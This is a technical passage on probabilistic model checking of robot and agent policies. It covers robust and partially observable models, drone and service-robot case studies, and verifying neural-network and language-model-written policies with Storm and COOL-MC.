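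Bisimulation minimisation merges states that have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. Storm uses it to shrink the Orchard model by 95%. The chance of winning is the same with three apples and one cherry left as with one apple and three cherries. The four trees can hold 625 combinations of fruit, but only 70 remain if we ignore which tree is which. The reduced model gives the same answer as the full one if the query uses only labels that the reduction preserved. To answer a query about cherries, we need a model that still distinguishes them from apples.

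If a model is still too large, the modeller has to simplify it by hand, for instance by using a coarser grid or leaving out the battery. Unlike bisimulation, this can change the computed probability, and a certificate for the simplified model doesn't show by how much.

### Transition probabilities that may be wrong

In an interval MDP, the modeller gives a range for each transition probability instead of an exact number. The robust value of a policy is its success probability in the worst case, when the actual probabilities are the least favourable ones within the ranges. To find the policy with the highest robust value, the model checker adds a minimum to the Bellman equation:

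$$x_s = \max_a\; \min_{p\in U(s,a)}\; \sum_{s'} p(s')\cdot x_{s'}.$$

$U(s,a)$ is the set of all probability distributions that stay within the ranges for action $a$ in state $s$. To find the minimum, the program first gives each successor its lowest allowed probability, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the successor that has the lowest value.

Suppose the crash probability of "go" could be up to 0.04 higher than in the model, with the probability of reaching the goal lower by the same amount. In the worst case, "go" reaches the goal with probability 0.76, returns to the start with probability 0.15 and crashes with probability 0.09. Always taking the detour then succeeds with probability 0.76/0.85, or about 0.894. The ramp is therefore the robust choice, because it still guarantees 0.90. It becomes the better option once the crash probability of "go" is more than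 0.035 above its original value.

This conclusion assumes that the ramp's probabilities are exact. If the crash probability there could also be 0.04 higher, the ramp guarantees a success probability of only 0.86, and the detour is again the best choice. A modeller who gives probability ranges only for the actions that seem doubtful therefore favours the others.

Volk and colleagues examined how much the result for Orchard depends on the die being fair. They replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face with the interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The highest winning probability, 0.6314 with a fair die, fell to 0.4315 in the worst case and rose to 0.7961 in the best. They conclude that these small changes to the die affect the result much more than the player's choices do.

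An interval MDP lets the die have a different bias in every state of the game. A real die with one fixed bias could not change the result more than this, and would probably change it less. The same is true of a robot whose crash probabilities all depend on one slippery floor.

For such cases, Storm offers parametric models, in which several transitions can share an unknown number. Let $d$ be the additional crash probability of both the ramp and "go". The ramp then succeeds with probability $0.90 - d$ and the detour with $(0.80-d)/0.85$, while crawling stays at 0.88. The detour is best when $d$ is below 0.052, and crawling is best above that. The ramp, which was the robust choice when only "go" was uncertain, is never best. In larger models, the formula for the success probability soon becomes unwieldy, but Storm can check whether a requirement holds for a whole range of parameter values without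 computing it.

### What data can say about the probabilities

Transition probabilities may come from trials, simulations, maintenance records or an expert's judgement. Their error can be estimated statistically only when they are based on data from actual or simulated runs.

Suppose engineers try "go" 100 times and the robot crashes five times. The estimated crash probability is 0.05, but the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.113. The detour is better than the ramp only if the true probability is below 0.085, so these 100 trials don't show which is better, even if the ramp's probabilities are exact.

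Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of how many trials are enough. For $n$ independent trials, the probability that the observed frequency $\hat p$ differs from the true probability $p$ by $t$ or more is limited by

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Estimating the probability of an action's outcome to within 0.035 with 95% confidence requires about 1,500 trials. Rare events require more trials. For example, to show with 95% confidence that an action crashes at most once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need 2,995 trials without a crash.

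A model contains many probabilities, and the final result is only reliable if all their intervals are correct. With 20 independent intervals at 95% confidence each, the probability that all of them contain their true values is only 0.36. The inequality requires about 4,300 trials per interval, instead of 1,500, to give 95% confidence that 1,000 intervals are all correct. Engineers can run fewer trials by using the same estimate for many similar states, such as all straight stretches of corridor, but they must then assume that these states are alike.

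If all the intervals are correct, the robust value is a lower limit on how often the robust policy will succeed in the real building. This guarantee is partly statistical and partly computed, and it requires that the trials were independent, that conditions have not changed since, and that the model has the right states.

### When the agent cannot see its state

An ordinary Pmax query also assumes that the agent always knows its current state, but a real robot has only sensor readings. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), each state produces an observation, and the policy may use only past observations and actions.

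Suppose a robot restarts after a power cut in one of two corridors, which are equally likely and look the same. In corridor A, the goal is on the left and a stairwell is on the right. In corridor B, they are swapped. An ordinary Pmax query returns 1 because it allows policies that choose the turn based on the corridor, and such a policy can always turn toward the goal. The actual robot can't tell which corridor it is in, so its probability of reaching the goal without crashing is at most 0.5.

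Suppose the robot can also read a sign, and that each reading independently names the correct corridor with probability 0.9. After one reading of "A", the robot's belief (the probability it assigns to each state) is 0.9 for corridor A. After two, it is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. More readings can bring the robot arbitrarily close to certainty, but it never becomes certain. For every policy there is a slightly better one, so no policy is optimal.

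For POMDPs in general, computing the best policy is undecidable even if the mission is only to reach a goal. A policy may need unlimited memory, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Storm therefore explores only some of the beliefs and returns a lower and an upper bound on the probability. Volk and colleagues used this method on a version of Orchard in which someone secretly steals fruit before the game. Both bounds on the winning probability were 0.6599 to four decimals, compared with 0.6657 for a player who can see the trees. Hidden information makes little difference in this game, but it halves the success probability in the two corridors without a sign.

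Missions that never end, such as repeatedly returning to a charger, are harder still, because no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy has any chance of success. An algorithm can decide whether some policy succeeds with probability 1. The answer depends only on which states the agent considers possible, not on how likely each one is. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) builds on this result.

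Their method looks for sets of states where a single policy is certain to succeed from every state in the set. In the example, corridor A alone is such a set, and so is corridor B, but the two together are not, because they require opposite turns. A method that checks each state separately would wrongly treat success as certain before the robot has read the sign. Zhou and colleagues count only the probability that the belief assigns to a set with a common policy. After one reading of "A", this is 0.9, a proven lower bound on the probability of success.

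A search program then simulates possible futures to look for actions that increase this bound. Once the agent's belief lies entirely within a certified set, the agent can switch to the policy that guarantees success. In the experiments, the method found reliable policies in cases where earlier methods failed and also worked on three standard benchmark problems. The bound holds only if the POMDP's transition and sensor probabilities are correct.

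### A state that is missing from the model

In the five-state model, "go" returns the robot to the start in 15% of attempts. Suppose these returns happen because a door is locked on 15% of nights and stays locked until morning, so retrying on the same night always fails. The policy "always detour, then go" then succeeds with probability 0.80 instead of 0.941, which is worse than the ramp. The best plan would be to take the detour once and use the ramp after a return, which succeeds with probability 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.935.

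None of the methods in this section would reveal the door by itself. A certificate would confirm 0.941, because that is the correct answer for the model. Benchmarks test whether tools calculate correctly on the models they are given. Even thousands of trials would confirm the probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, with narrow intervals, if each trial took place on a different night. Sensitivity analysis covers only the uncertainties the modeller has included in the model. A POMDP could represent the door as a hidden part of the state, but only if the modeller already suspected it was there. Discovering the door requires talking to the people who work in the building or watching the robot make a second attempt on the same night.

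## Case studies on drones, vehicles and service robots

Researchers have applied probabilistic model checking to delivery robots, search drones, warehouse robots and teams of people and machines. They tested most of the resulting policies only in simulation or not at all. The study that drew on months of experience with real robots does not report how often the missions succeeded.

### Missions that may be only partly possible

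Office robots often find doors closed. Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, present a planning method for such robots and illustrate it with a simulated office. The robot has to visit three rooms without entering a spot where it would block a fire exit:

$$(\neg\textit{exit}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{room}_1)\wedge(\neg\textit{exit}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{room}_2)\wedge(\neg\textit{exit}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{room}_3).$$

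The robot is supposed to avoid the exit at all times, but this formula allows it to go there after visiting the third room. The method accepts only co-safe formulas, so the designer can't write "always".

Each door is open with probability 0.9. The direct route from the robot's starting point ends at the fire exit with probability 0.2, so the best policy takes a detour. After that, only a closed door can stop the robot, so it succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

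In the other 27% of runs, the robot finds a closed door and can no longer fulfil the mission. An ordinary Pmax policy then no longer guides the robot, because every action has a success probability of zero. Lacerda and colleagues therefore rank three aims: maximise the probability of success, then maximise progress through the mission, then minimise the expected time. They measure progress on the formula's automaton, where each newly visited room brings the robot closer to the accepting state. Value iteration stores one value per aim for every state and uses a lower-ranked aim only to break ties between actions.

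A robot that stops at the first closed door visits 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.44 of the three rooms on average. A robot that carries on to the remaining rooms visits 2.7 on average. Both have a satisfaction probability of 0.729, so that probability does not reflect the improvement.

Lacerda and colleagues also tried a more flexible method, which assigns a penalty for ignoring parts of the mission. With suitable penalties, a robot could cross the forbidden spot to reach a room it could not otherwise reach. This method needs a much larger model and ran out of memory when the office had eight rooms.

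The ranked method also ran on real robots in STRANDS, a European research project that placed mobile robots in offices and in an elder-care facility in Vienna. Robots using this kind of MDP worked for more than eight months in total. For each stretch of the route and time of day, the model's probability of getting through and expected travel time came from the robots' own travel records.

The largest site was an office of more than 2,000 square metres in Milton Keynes, England. The robot's map had 94 locations, and at four doors the robot had to wait for someone to hold the door open. Its task was to collect an object from one person, take it to another, and bring it back if the recipient did not take it. In simplified notation, the formula was

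$$\mathsf{F}\big((\textit{nothing handed over} \vee \textit{delivered} \vee \textit{returned}) \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\textit{waiting place}\big).$$

The robot goes to a waiting place at the end so that it doesn't stand awkwardly beside someone after the handover. The MDP had 10,976 states, and its product with the automaton had 16,672. Building the model, computing the policy and preparing it for the robot took less than seven seconds, which is fast enough to plan each delivery when someone requests it.

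Under the formula, a mission succeeds even if the sender never hands over an object or the robot brings it back. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the robot did its job, but a satisfaction probability of 0.99 would not mean that 99% of objects reach their recipients. The paper gives neither a computed probability for this mission nor a count of completed deliveries. It does show that a robot can plan this way in a working office, which simulations alone could not show.

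### A faster policy that succeeded less often

Researchers at the University of Glasgow and elsewhere studied a drone that searches an area for objects and carries them to a depot. They began with a detailed simulation of the drone in an indoor flight laboratory, including its battery, camera and gripper. A rotor failed in 3.35% of 2,000 simulated missions, and the gripper failed in 1.05%. They used these frequencies in a much simpler PRISM model, in which the drone moves between the squares of a grid.

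The first PRISM model had a fixed search pattern, so only the durations of actions were left open. Two objects can be placed on a 7 × 4 grid in 378 ways, and the model for each placement has about 200,000 states. The queries `Pmin=? [ F success ]` and `Pmax=? [ F success ]` gave lower and upper bounds on the success probability. Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues report in *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis* that the simulation results fell within these bounds. This suggests that the grid model kept the details that matter for success. It does not test the predictions against a real drone, because the model's fault probabilities came from the same simulation.

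The next model, from Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues' *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* (2018), lets the drone choose when to recharge. The computed policy minimises expected mission time and also raises the probability of success. Across six layouts, that probability was between 0.970 and 0.987, compared with 0.948 to 0.962 for the fixed rules, and expected mission times fell by 39% to 60%. The fixed rules send the drone to recharge when its battery is low, whereas the computed policy does so when the drone is close to its base, even if the battery is not low. A designer could adopt this rule without using the rest of the policy.

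Choosing the search path was harder, because the drone has to search without access to the objects' positions. If the model gives the objects fixed positions, the optimal policy sends the drone straight to them. A POMDP can hide the positions, but PRISM's support for POMDPs was then too limited for models of this size. Giaquinta and colleagues instead used an ordinary MDP in which, if $k$ objects remain and $n$ squares are unexplored, the next unexplored square contains an object with probability $k/n$. The state then has to record only which squares the drone has explored and how many objects remain.

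Fraser and colleagues later put a policy of this kind into the detailed simulation, with three objects on a 5 × 5 grid. They ran 4,000 missions with it and 4,000 with the fixed search pattern:

| | Fixed pattern | Computed policy |
|---|---|---|
| missions completed | 69.7% | 63.3% |
| average mission time | 178 s | 139 s |
| missions with a rotor fault | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| missions with missed objects | 24.9% | 28.9% |

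The computed policy was faster but succeeded less often, partly because its MDP left out faults such as dropping an object. To keep the policy small enough to use, Fraser and colleagues had also cut its list of about 400 million states to the roughly 4,000 that the drone could reach under the policy in the model. A fault in the simulation could therefore put the drone in a state for which the list had no action. This happened in 332 missions (8.3%). The drone then returned to the fixed pattern and completed only 47% of these missions.

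The paper reports a success rate of 63.3% both when the 332 missions are counted by their actual results and when they are all counted as failures. This is inconsistent, because about 156 of them succeeded and the two rates should therefore differ by 3.9 percentage points. The rate based on actual results may have been about 67%, which is still below that of the fixed pattern.

The lower success rate is consistent with the model-checking result, which minimised mission time in a model without these faults. It shows why it is useful to test a policy outside the MDP, even if only in a more detailed simulation. Fraser and colleagues report no flights of a real drone under the computed policy.

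### People inside the model

A robot that crosses a pavement needs a model of the people walking there. In *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (2018), Junges, Jansen and colleagues built one from experiments in which people walking through a virtual environment had to follow a path, avoid obstacles and collect litter. A learning algorithm had turned the data into scores for turning left, going straight and turning right, based on the distance and direction of nearby objects.

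To turn the scores $q_i$ into probabilities, Junges and colleagues used the softmax function

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the person's behaviour varies. Suppose the three movements have scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With $\tau = 0.1$, the person chooses them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With $\tau = 1$, the probabilities are 37%, 33% and 30%, so the person largely ignores the surroundings.

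The scores depend on the nearest obstacle, but two obstacles may be equally near. The data then do not determine how the person moves, so the model leaves the choice open. An ordinary Pmax query would resolve this choice in the robot's favour, as if the person always cooperated. Junges and colleagues instead used a stochastic game, in which one player controls the robot and an opponent makes the open choices about the person. The robot's policy then has to work whatever the opponent chooses.

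Games of this kind take a lot of computation to solve. Those on an 8 × 8 grid had between 2.5 and 16 million states, and one on an 11 × 11 grid took 70 hours to check. Junges and colleagues therefore added a fixed rule for ties in some experiments, which turns the game back into an MDP.

In one such MDP, the robot had to cross an 8 × 8 grid without occupying the same square as the person. The two objectives were ¬crash U≤10 goal and ¬crash U≤30 goal. These are two of the best available policies:

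| Policy | Success within 10 steps | Success within 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| hurried | 92% | 93% |
| patient | 90% | 99% |

The patient policy lowers the rate of early arrivals by two percentage points but raises the overall rate of successful crossings by six. A designer who optimized only for results within 10 steps would not have seen how much safer waiting is.

The 99% figure applies to a modelled person who behaves strangely. When Junges and colleagues checked the human model alone on a 20 × 20 grid, most walks to the other side took more than 30 steps, because the model rewards a walker for reaching points on the path but does not penalise walking in circles. Walkers also often left the grid, because the learned scores do not account for its edges. The modelled person either ignores the robot or treats it as a stationary obstacle, and has no memory of earlier moves. Junges and colleagues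 did not test the policies with people. Model checking exposed these faults before anyone relied on the human model to steer a robot, which may be the study's most useful result.

PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* models a drone that photographs points on a road network and a remote operator who judges the images and sometimes chooses the route. If an image is not good enough, the drone must take another. The operator is less accurate when tired, and accuracy can also depend on workload. For example, a fatigue factor of 0.8 lowers accuracy from 0.9 to 0.72, which raises the average number of images per point from 1.11 to 1.39.

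The main query minimises the expected time to visit three of the points, and another shows the trade-off between time and flights through restricted zones. The case study gives no probability of mission success and describes no test flights.

It also contains a small mistake that shows how easily a human model can go wrong. In the game version, the line for a tired operator with a high workload is

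```
accu_load2*fd:(s'=1) + (1-accu_load2*fd):(s'=1);
```

The value 1 means that the operator's analysis was good, and 2 means that it was bad. The second outcome should be 2, as it is in the MDP version. In the published model, an operator who is both tired and overworked never makes a mistake. The model checker accepts this because the line's probabilities add up to 1.

*Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2025) considers two workers and two robots that harvest grapes, monitor vines and identify grape varieties in a Portuguese vineyard. It models each worker with only a few numbers per task. At each attempt, a worker identifies a variety with probability 0.99 and a robot with probability 0.97. Each task also has a number that represents fatigue for a worker and battery use for a robot. The mission must satisfy `P>=0.95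 [ F "success" ]`.

Retries can make this threshold easy to reach. A robot that has one attempt at each of three identification tasks completes them all with probability 0.97³, or about 0.913. With two attempts per task, the probability rises to about 0.997. This calculation assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. However, Vázquez and colleagues list hardware failures among the causes of a failed task, and a robot whose camera is broken would fail the second attempt too.

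### Why larger missions remain difficult

Some obstacles in the older drone studies are now smaller. Storm can calculate bounds for POMDPs, and its Python interface can apply a policy to a model directly, whereas Fraser and colleagues had to export each policy from PRISM and import it again before analysing it. The number of states remains a problem. Fraser and colleagues' largest model, with two drones on a 5 × 4 grid, had 1.2 billion states and took more than ten hours to check.

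Vázquez and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2025. Their MDP for two workers, two robots and three tasks had 270 million states, and PRISM did not finish checking it within the time limit. With ten tasks, the computer ran out of its 8 GB of memory. Neither PRISM nor Storm offered the query they wanted, which combined expected cost until completion with success probability.

An ordinary planner first assigns and orders the tasks, ignoring chance. A second program then adds failure probabilities and retries to the plan, producing a Markov chain. A search algorithm varies the number of retries, and PRISM computes the success probability and cost of each version. For the vineyard with ten tasks, the largest chain had 1.8 million states, and the whole procedure took just over two minutes.

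The first planner may choose a poor allocation, which the later steps cannot change. In two examples small enough to solve as full MDPs, doing so gave better combinations of cost and success. The computed probability is still valid for the returned plan, but a better plan may exist.

Even a small model can take a long time to build. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) analysed the decision program of a real logistics system in which three mobile robots carry workpieces between stations. Their software translates the program into a Markov chain for Storm. The models were small by Storm's standards, with between 1,799 and 45,743 states, yet the largest took more than seven hours to process. The translation took all but 36 minutes of that time.

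One of the requirements was

$$P_{>0}\big[\,\textit{no error}\;\mathsf{U}\;(\textit{no error}\wedge\textit{done})\,\big].$$

This requirement has the same form as the repaired delivery mission, ¬crash U (goal ∧ ¬crash), but its threshold is so weak that a system satisfies it even if it completes its work without an error only once in a million attempts. A second requirement is that the robots' battery levels and locations be safe with probability 1. Both queries return only yes or no, so neither gives a success rate to compare with the robots' performance.

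Yang and Holvoet split the largest case into 11 smaller ones to find mistakes faster. They could build and check all 11 in 25 minutes with NuSMV, a model checker that does not handle probabilities. An error in a small case proves that the program is faulty, but the full system may still have an error even if the small cases have none.

### Predicted and observed success

None of these studies compares a computed probability with the success rate of a real robot. The closest is the comparison between the drone's grid model and the simulation that supplied its fault probabilities. Robots that plan every mission with a model checker could provide better evidence. If the robot stores the computed probability before each trip, its owner can later check whether the predictions are well calibrated, for example whether about 90% of the trips with predictions near 0.9 succeeded.

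Such a test needs many trips. Suppose the delivery robot from the five-state model always takes the detour and succeeds on 94 of 100 trips. The 95% confidence interval for its success probability is then 0.874 to 0.978, which is consistent with the predicted 0.941 but also with 0.90. After about 500 trips, the interval would extend about two percentage points either side of the observed rate.

The test trips also have to be separate from those used to estimate the transition probabilities. Otherwise the test mainly shows that the model can reproduce the data it was built from. The trips should cover different times of day and, if the robot will work elsewhere, more than one building, because a model may be accurate in one office but omit a locked door in another.

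Even with the right states and careful measurements, observed success is likely to fall somewhat short of the prediction. The model checker chooses the policy with the highest estimated probability, which favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high. Suppose two routes both succeed with probability 0.90, and engineers estimate each from 100 trials, with a typical error of 0.03. The model checker selects the route with the higher estimate, which is about 0.917 on average, but the robot still succeeds with probability 0.90. The expected gap grows when there are more routes to choose from, so a robot's owner should be cautious about a prediction that only just meets a safety threshold.

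## Measuring policies learned or written by AI

A Pmax query returns the best policy for a model, but many agents run a policy from another source, such as a neural network that learned by trial and error. A model checker can also measure how well such a policy performs.

### Querying the policy in every reachable state

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that connects learned policies to Storm. The tool starts in the model's initial state, queries the policy for an action and adds only the states that this action can lead to. It repeats this for every new state until no more appear. Storm then computes the satisfaction probability on the resulting induced Markov chain. For a policy that crawls in the five-state model, the chain contains only the start, the goal and the parked state.

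COOL-MC needs only the actions the policy chooses, so the network's size and structure don't matter. The chain can also be much smaller than the full model. In a taxi environment with 8,576 states, a trained network could reach only 252. In a 10 × 10 grid with two moving obstacles, the network still reached a million states, but the number of transitions fell from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could check the chain, which took 52 minutes to build. On a 12 × 12 grid, the check failed even with the policy fixed.

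One of the test environments is Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes, where an agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. An agent controlled by a trained network fell into the water with probability 0.18. The best possible success probability is 0.822, so most of this risk comes from the ice, not the network. Storm also shows where the risk arises, because it computes a value for every state. The agent reached one tile safely with probability 1, but if it then slipped sideways, its probability of reaching the goal fell to 0.76.

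If a model is small enough to solve in full, the policy's result can be checked against the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy can achieve. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does this for a model of intensive care and finds the policy's result consistent with those bounds.

### Calculation compared with sampling

The alternative is to run the policy many times in a simulator and count. Suppose we want to show that a robot crashes on fewer than 1% of trips. If the true crash rate were 1% or more, the probability of $n$ independent trips without a crash would be at most $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05:

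$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The robot therefore needs 299 trips without a crash. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on the automated design of control policies, uses the general form of this guarantee. The engineer chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ before the test, and if it finishes without a failure, the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$.

The number of trips needed does not depend on the number of states, so sampling is attractive for large models, and it also works for policies with memory. However, a good robot can easily fail the test. If its true crash rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it completes 299 trips without a crash only 22% of the time. An engineer who wants to allow for one crash has to plan 473 trips from the start. Calculation on the induced chain gives the 0.5% directly, up to a small numerical error, and can also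 prove that a crash is impossible, which sampling cannot do.

Sampling is also difficult for missions that have no deadline, because testers have to choose a time limit for the simulation, and a robot still waiting at that limit might have delivered later.

Sampling still needs a model if the trips take place in a simulator. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method in which a neural network picks the actions while a program simulates the MDP, and notes that this requires a formal model that a computer can execute. Both approaches will miss obstacles that the model leaves out, such as a locked door.

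### Networks written by a language model

In November 2026, Gross used COOL-MC to measure neural network policies that language models had written without training the networks. The models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, received the environment's PRISM code, the requirement and the shape of a small neural network, and had to write every weight as a number.

This is possible because a few artificial neurons can express an exact rule. A common type of neuron outputs $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$. If the fuel level is a whole number, then

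$$\mathrm{relu}(\textit{fuel}-3)-\mathrm{relu}(\textit{fuel}-4)$$

is 1 when the taxi has at least 4 units of fuel and 0 otherwise. Another neuron can combine two such tests into "both are true", and a large weight from there to an action makes the network choose it. A language model can therefore decide on a policy in words and translate it into weights.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The language model writes the network, and a program checks that the weights have the right shape and produce the intended actions in some example states.
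2. The language model sees states in which the network's action is not optimal, and edits the weights.
3. Storm computes the satisfaction probability. If it is too low, the language model receives the number, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and edits the weights again.

Gross tested three environments: Frozen Lake, a taxi that has to complete two jobs, and a simple stock market. Each environment was run three times with each of two language models, for 18 runs in total. In every run, the network came within 0.0001 of the optimal probability after the first step. That probability is 0.822 for Frozen Lake and 1 for the other two.

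Across all the experiments, 40 of the language models' 95 answers had the wrong shape because of clerical errors, usually a row or two too many or too few in a table of weights. The automatic check caught these errors before they reached Storm.

### High accuracy with a success probability of zero

A harder test added a safety requirement for the taxi. Its tank holds 10 units of fuel, and every action outside the gas station uses one. The taxi must complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units left:

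$$P_{\ge 1}\big[\neg(\textit{passenger} \wedge \textit{fuel} < 4)\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{jobs\_done}=2\big].$$

When the language models were asked only for a network that completes two jobs, four of the six networks they wrote also met this requirement. The other two completed both jobs every time but met the requirement with probability 0. When the prompt contained the requirement, all six runs ended with a network that met it.

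In one of these six runs, the second step made the policy much worse. Machine-learning researchers often judge a policy by its accuracy, the share of states in which it picks an optimal action. Here accuracy and satisfaction probability moved in opposite directions:

| Stage of the run | Accuracy | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| network as first written | 37.9% | 1 |
| after edits to improve accuracy | 98.4% | 0 |
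| after one round of feedback from the model checker | not reported | 1 |

Accuracy gives every state the same weight, even those the policy never reaches. A taxi that always takes one good route can have a poor action stored for every other street and still complete its jobs. But one bad action is enough to ruin a policy if every run passes through the state where it is taken. A robot that has to cross a 100-square corridor and turns back at one square has an accuracy of 99%, but never arrives. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of a Frozen Lake policy that falls into a hole because of an error in a single state, and recommends judging policies by simulated runs.

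A policy with perfect accuracy can still fail, because Gross also counts an action as correct if it ties for the best, such as "wait" in the corridor of the five-state model. The policy "detour, then wait forever" therefore has an accuracy of 100% and a success probability of 0.

### The third job

Gross also checked the six taxi networks written for two jobs, unchanged, on a model with three jobs. All six had been perfect on the original task. On the three-job model, four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two, one from each language model, completed it with probability 0.

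The two models behave identically until the second job is done, so the failures must occur after the goal of the original formula is reached, where the formula no longer imposes any requirement. The original check was correct, but it would have misled an owner who planned to keep the taxi running. Gross suggests checking a policy on a family of models, for example with different numbers of jobs. For a delivery robot, this would mean including the trip home and the next delivery in the mission.

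The experiments were small. The largest model had 16,496 states, the largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and each setting was run only three times. Frozen Lake is a well-known benchmark, so the language models may have seen solutions to it during training. They also received the full PRISM code, from which Storm can compute an optimal policy without a language model.

Storm calculates the result for each finished network, but the claim that language models write good networks is based on a sample of runs. All six runs with the fuel requirement succeeded. If we treat them as independent trials, the true success rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. This uncertainty matters less if somebody checks every network before use, because a failed attempt then wastes time but doesn't reduce safety.

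### Language models that choose each action

A language model can also be the policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) tested five small models that anyone can download and run. For each reachable state, a program described the state in a prompt, sent the prompt to the language model and extracted an action from the reply. If the reply contained no valid action, the program could substitute a default. The measured policy therefore consists of the prompt, the language model and the program that reads the reply, and a change to any of them can change the result.

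On Frozen Lake, four of the five language models fell into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for the trained network. The fifth, Mistral, had a probability of 0 because it never got far from the start. Its chain had only four states, while the shortest route to the goal passes through seven tiles, counting the first and last. Mistral therefore has the best result on the query "eventually water", but "not water until goal" would have returned 0 because it never reached the goal.

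These success rates are a poor guide to current language models, which are far more capable. The method's running time is a more lasting concern, because the language model has to reply for every state. One model that reasons before answering needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake and did not finish the stock market environment within five hours.

Asking a language model about selected states takes less computation, and the model checker can supply the correct answers. Gross and Spieker did this in 2026 to test language models as explainers, asking questions such as which action is best or whether a state is a dead end. Across seven environments, the strongest of three language models scored 85%, the next 70% and the smallest 43%, while random answers scored 51%. They caution that a language model that answers well about the best action would not necessarily reach the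 goal as a policy.

### Policies that choose at random

Many learning algorithms produce a policy that assigns a probability to each action and then draws one. COOL-MC originally handled such policies by following only the most likely action. Gross and Spieker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, replaced this shortcut in 2024 with a chain that includes every action the policy might take. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, the chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

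$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\cdot\delta(s,a)(s').$$

Suppose a delivery robot crawls with probability 0.6 and takes the detour with probability 0.4, and always picks "go" in the corridor. If we follow only the most likely action, the robot always crawls and never crashes. The full chain gives a crash probability of about 0.021.

In a version of the climbing game Crazy Climber, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 and the full calculation gave 1, the largest possible difference. This is probably because the game has no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move at each step makes an eventual collision certain. The two methods agreed in two other games. The full chain for Crazy Climber had five times as many states and took 22 minutes instead of about two and a half.

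Language models usually choose their words at random too. The software used in the 2025 tests did not provide the probabilities of the possible words, so the tests used a fixed random seed, which made the same prompt always produce the same reply. The results hold for this seeded version, and a product that samples its replies could behave differently.

### Plans that work in more than one building

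A policy for one building is of little use in another, and computing a new one each time can be slow. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had language models write lists of general rules instead. A rule might allow any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal, doesn't hit a wall and can't slip into the path of a moving obstacle. Before each mission, a model checker tests the stored list on a model of the new environment, and the robot uses the list only if it meets every requirement.

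If a rule allows several moves, the model checker evaluates the least favourable choice. If a list of rules passes, every policy that follows it meets all the requirements together.

In the main experiment, the robot had to visit three goals in order on a slippery grid. The requirements included reaching each goal with probability at least 0.8 and not entering the second before the first, again an until formula. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote rules from a few small grids, and the rules passed on about 90% of unseen grids of up to 20 × 20 squares. The best alternative, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, passed on 77% of the grids with random obstacles and 60% of those with a regular layout.

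In the remaining 10% of cases, the robot learns that the list is unsuitable before it sets out. It can then postpone the mission, request new rules or, for simpler requirements, compute a policy for that environment alone. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and computing a policy from scratch took 15 to 103 times as long. Writing a new list took about 13 minutes, so it saves time only if the robot can reuse the list several times.

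The language model's first attempts were much less reliable than in Gross's experiment, perhaps because general rules are harder to write than a policy for one known model. Without feedback or repair, these attempts passed on 76% of the random grids and 43% of the regular ones. In Pac-Man, where the limit on the probability of being caught was 0.56, no list or trained policy passed on games longer than 20 moves. The limit was strict, since at 50 moves even the best possible policy would only just meet it. Arya and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the models, which they assume to be exact.

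### What blocks the step to open-ended agents

All these measurements need a finite list of states with known transition probabilities. Nobody has such a list for the environment of an agent that books travel, edits software or answers customers. The agent's next state may be any web page or error message.

Engineers can sometimes build a finite model of a machine whose state consists of a few physical quantities. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) divides the continuous range of states into cells. A separate program finds every action the network could choose in each cell, and the model checker accounts for all of them. The resulting probability is less precise than one computed for individual states. For agents that act on the web, nobody has an equally natural way to divide the states into cells.

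Another option is to build a small model by hand and use it only to look for faults. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, argues that such a model is enough to debug policies from larger environments. In its example, a bridge failed with probability 3.55% under a trained network, and further analysis showed that the network gave the most weight to the first bridge even when another was in worse condition. A fault like this is a good reason to retrain the network. Even if the small model reveals no fault, the policy may still fail in situations the model leaves out.

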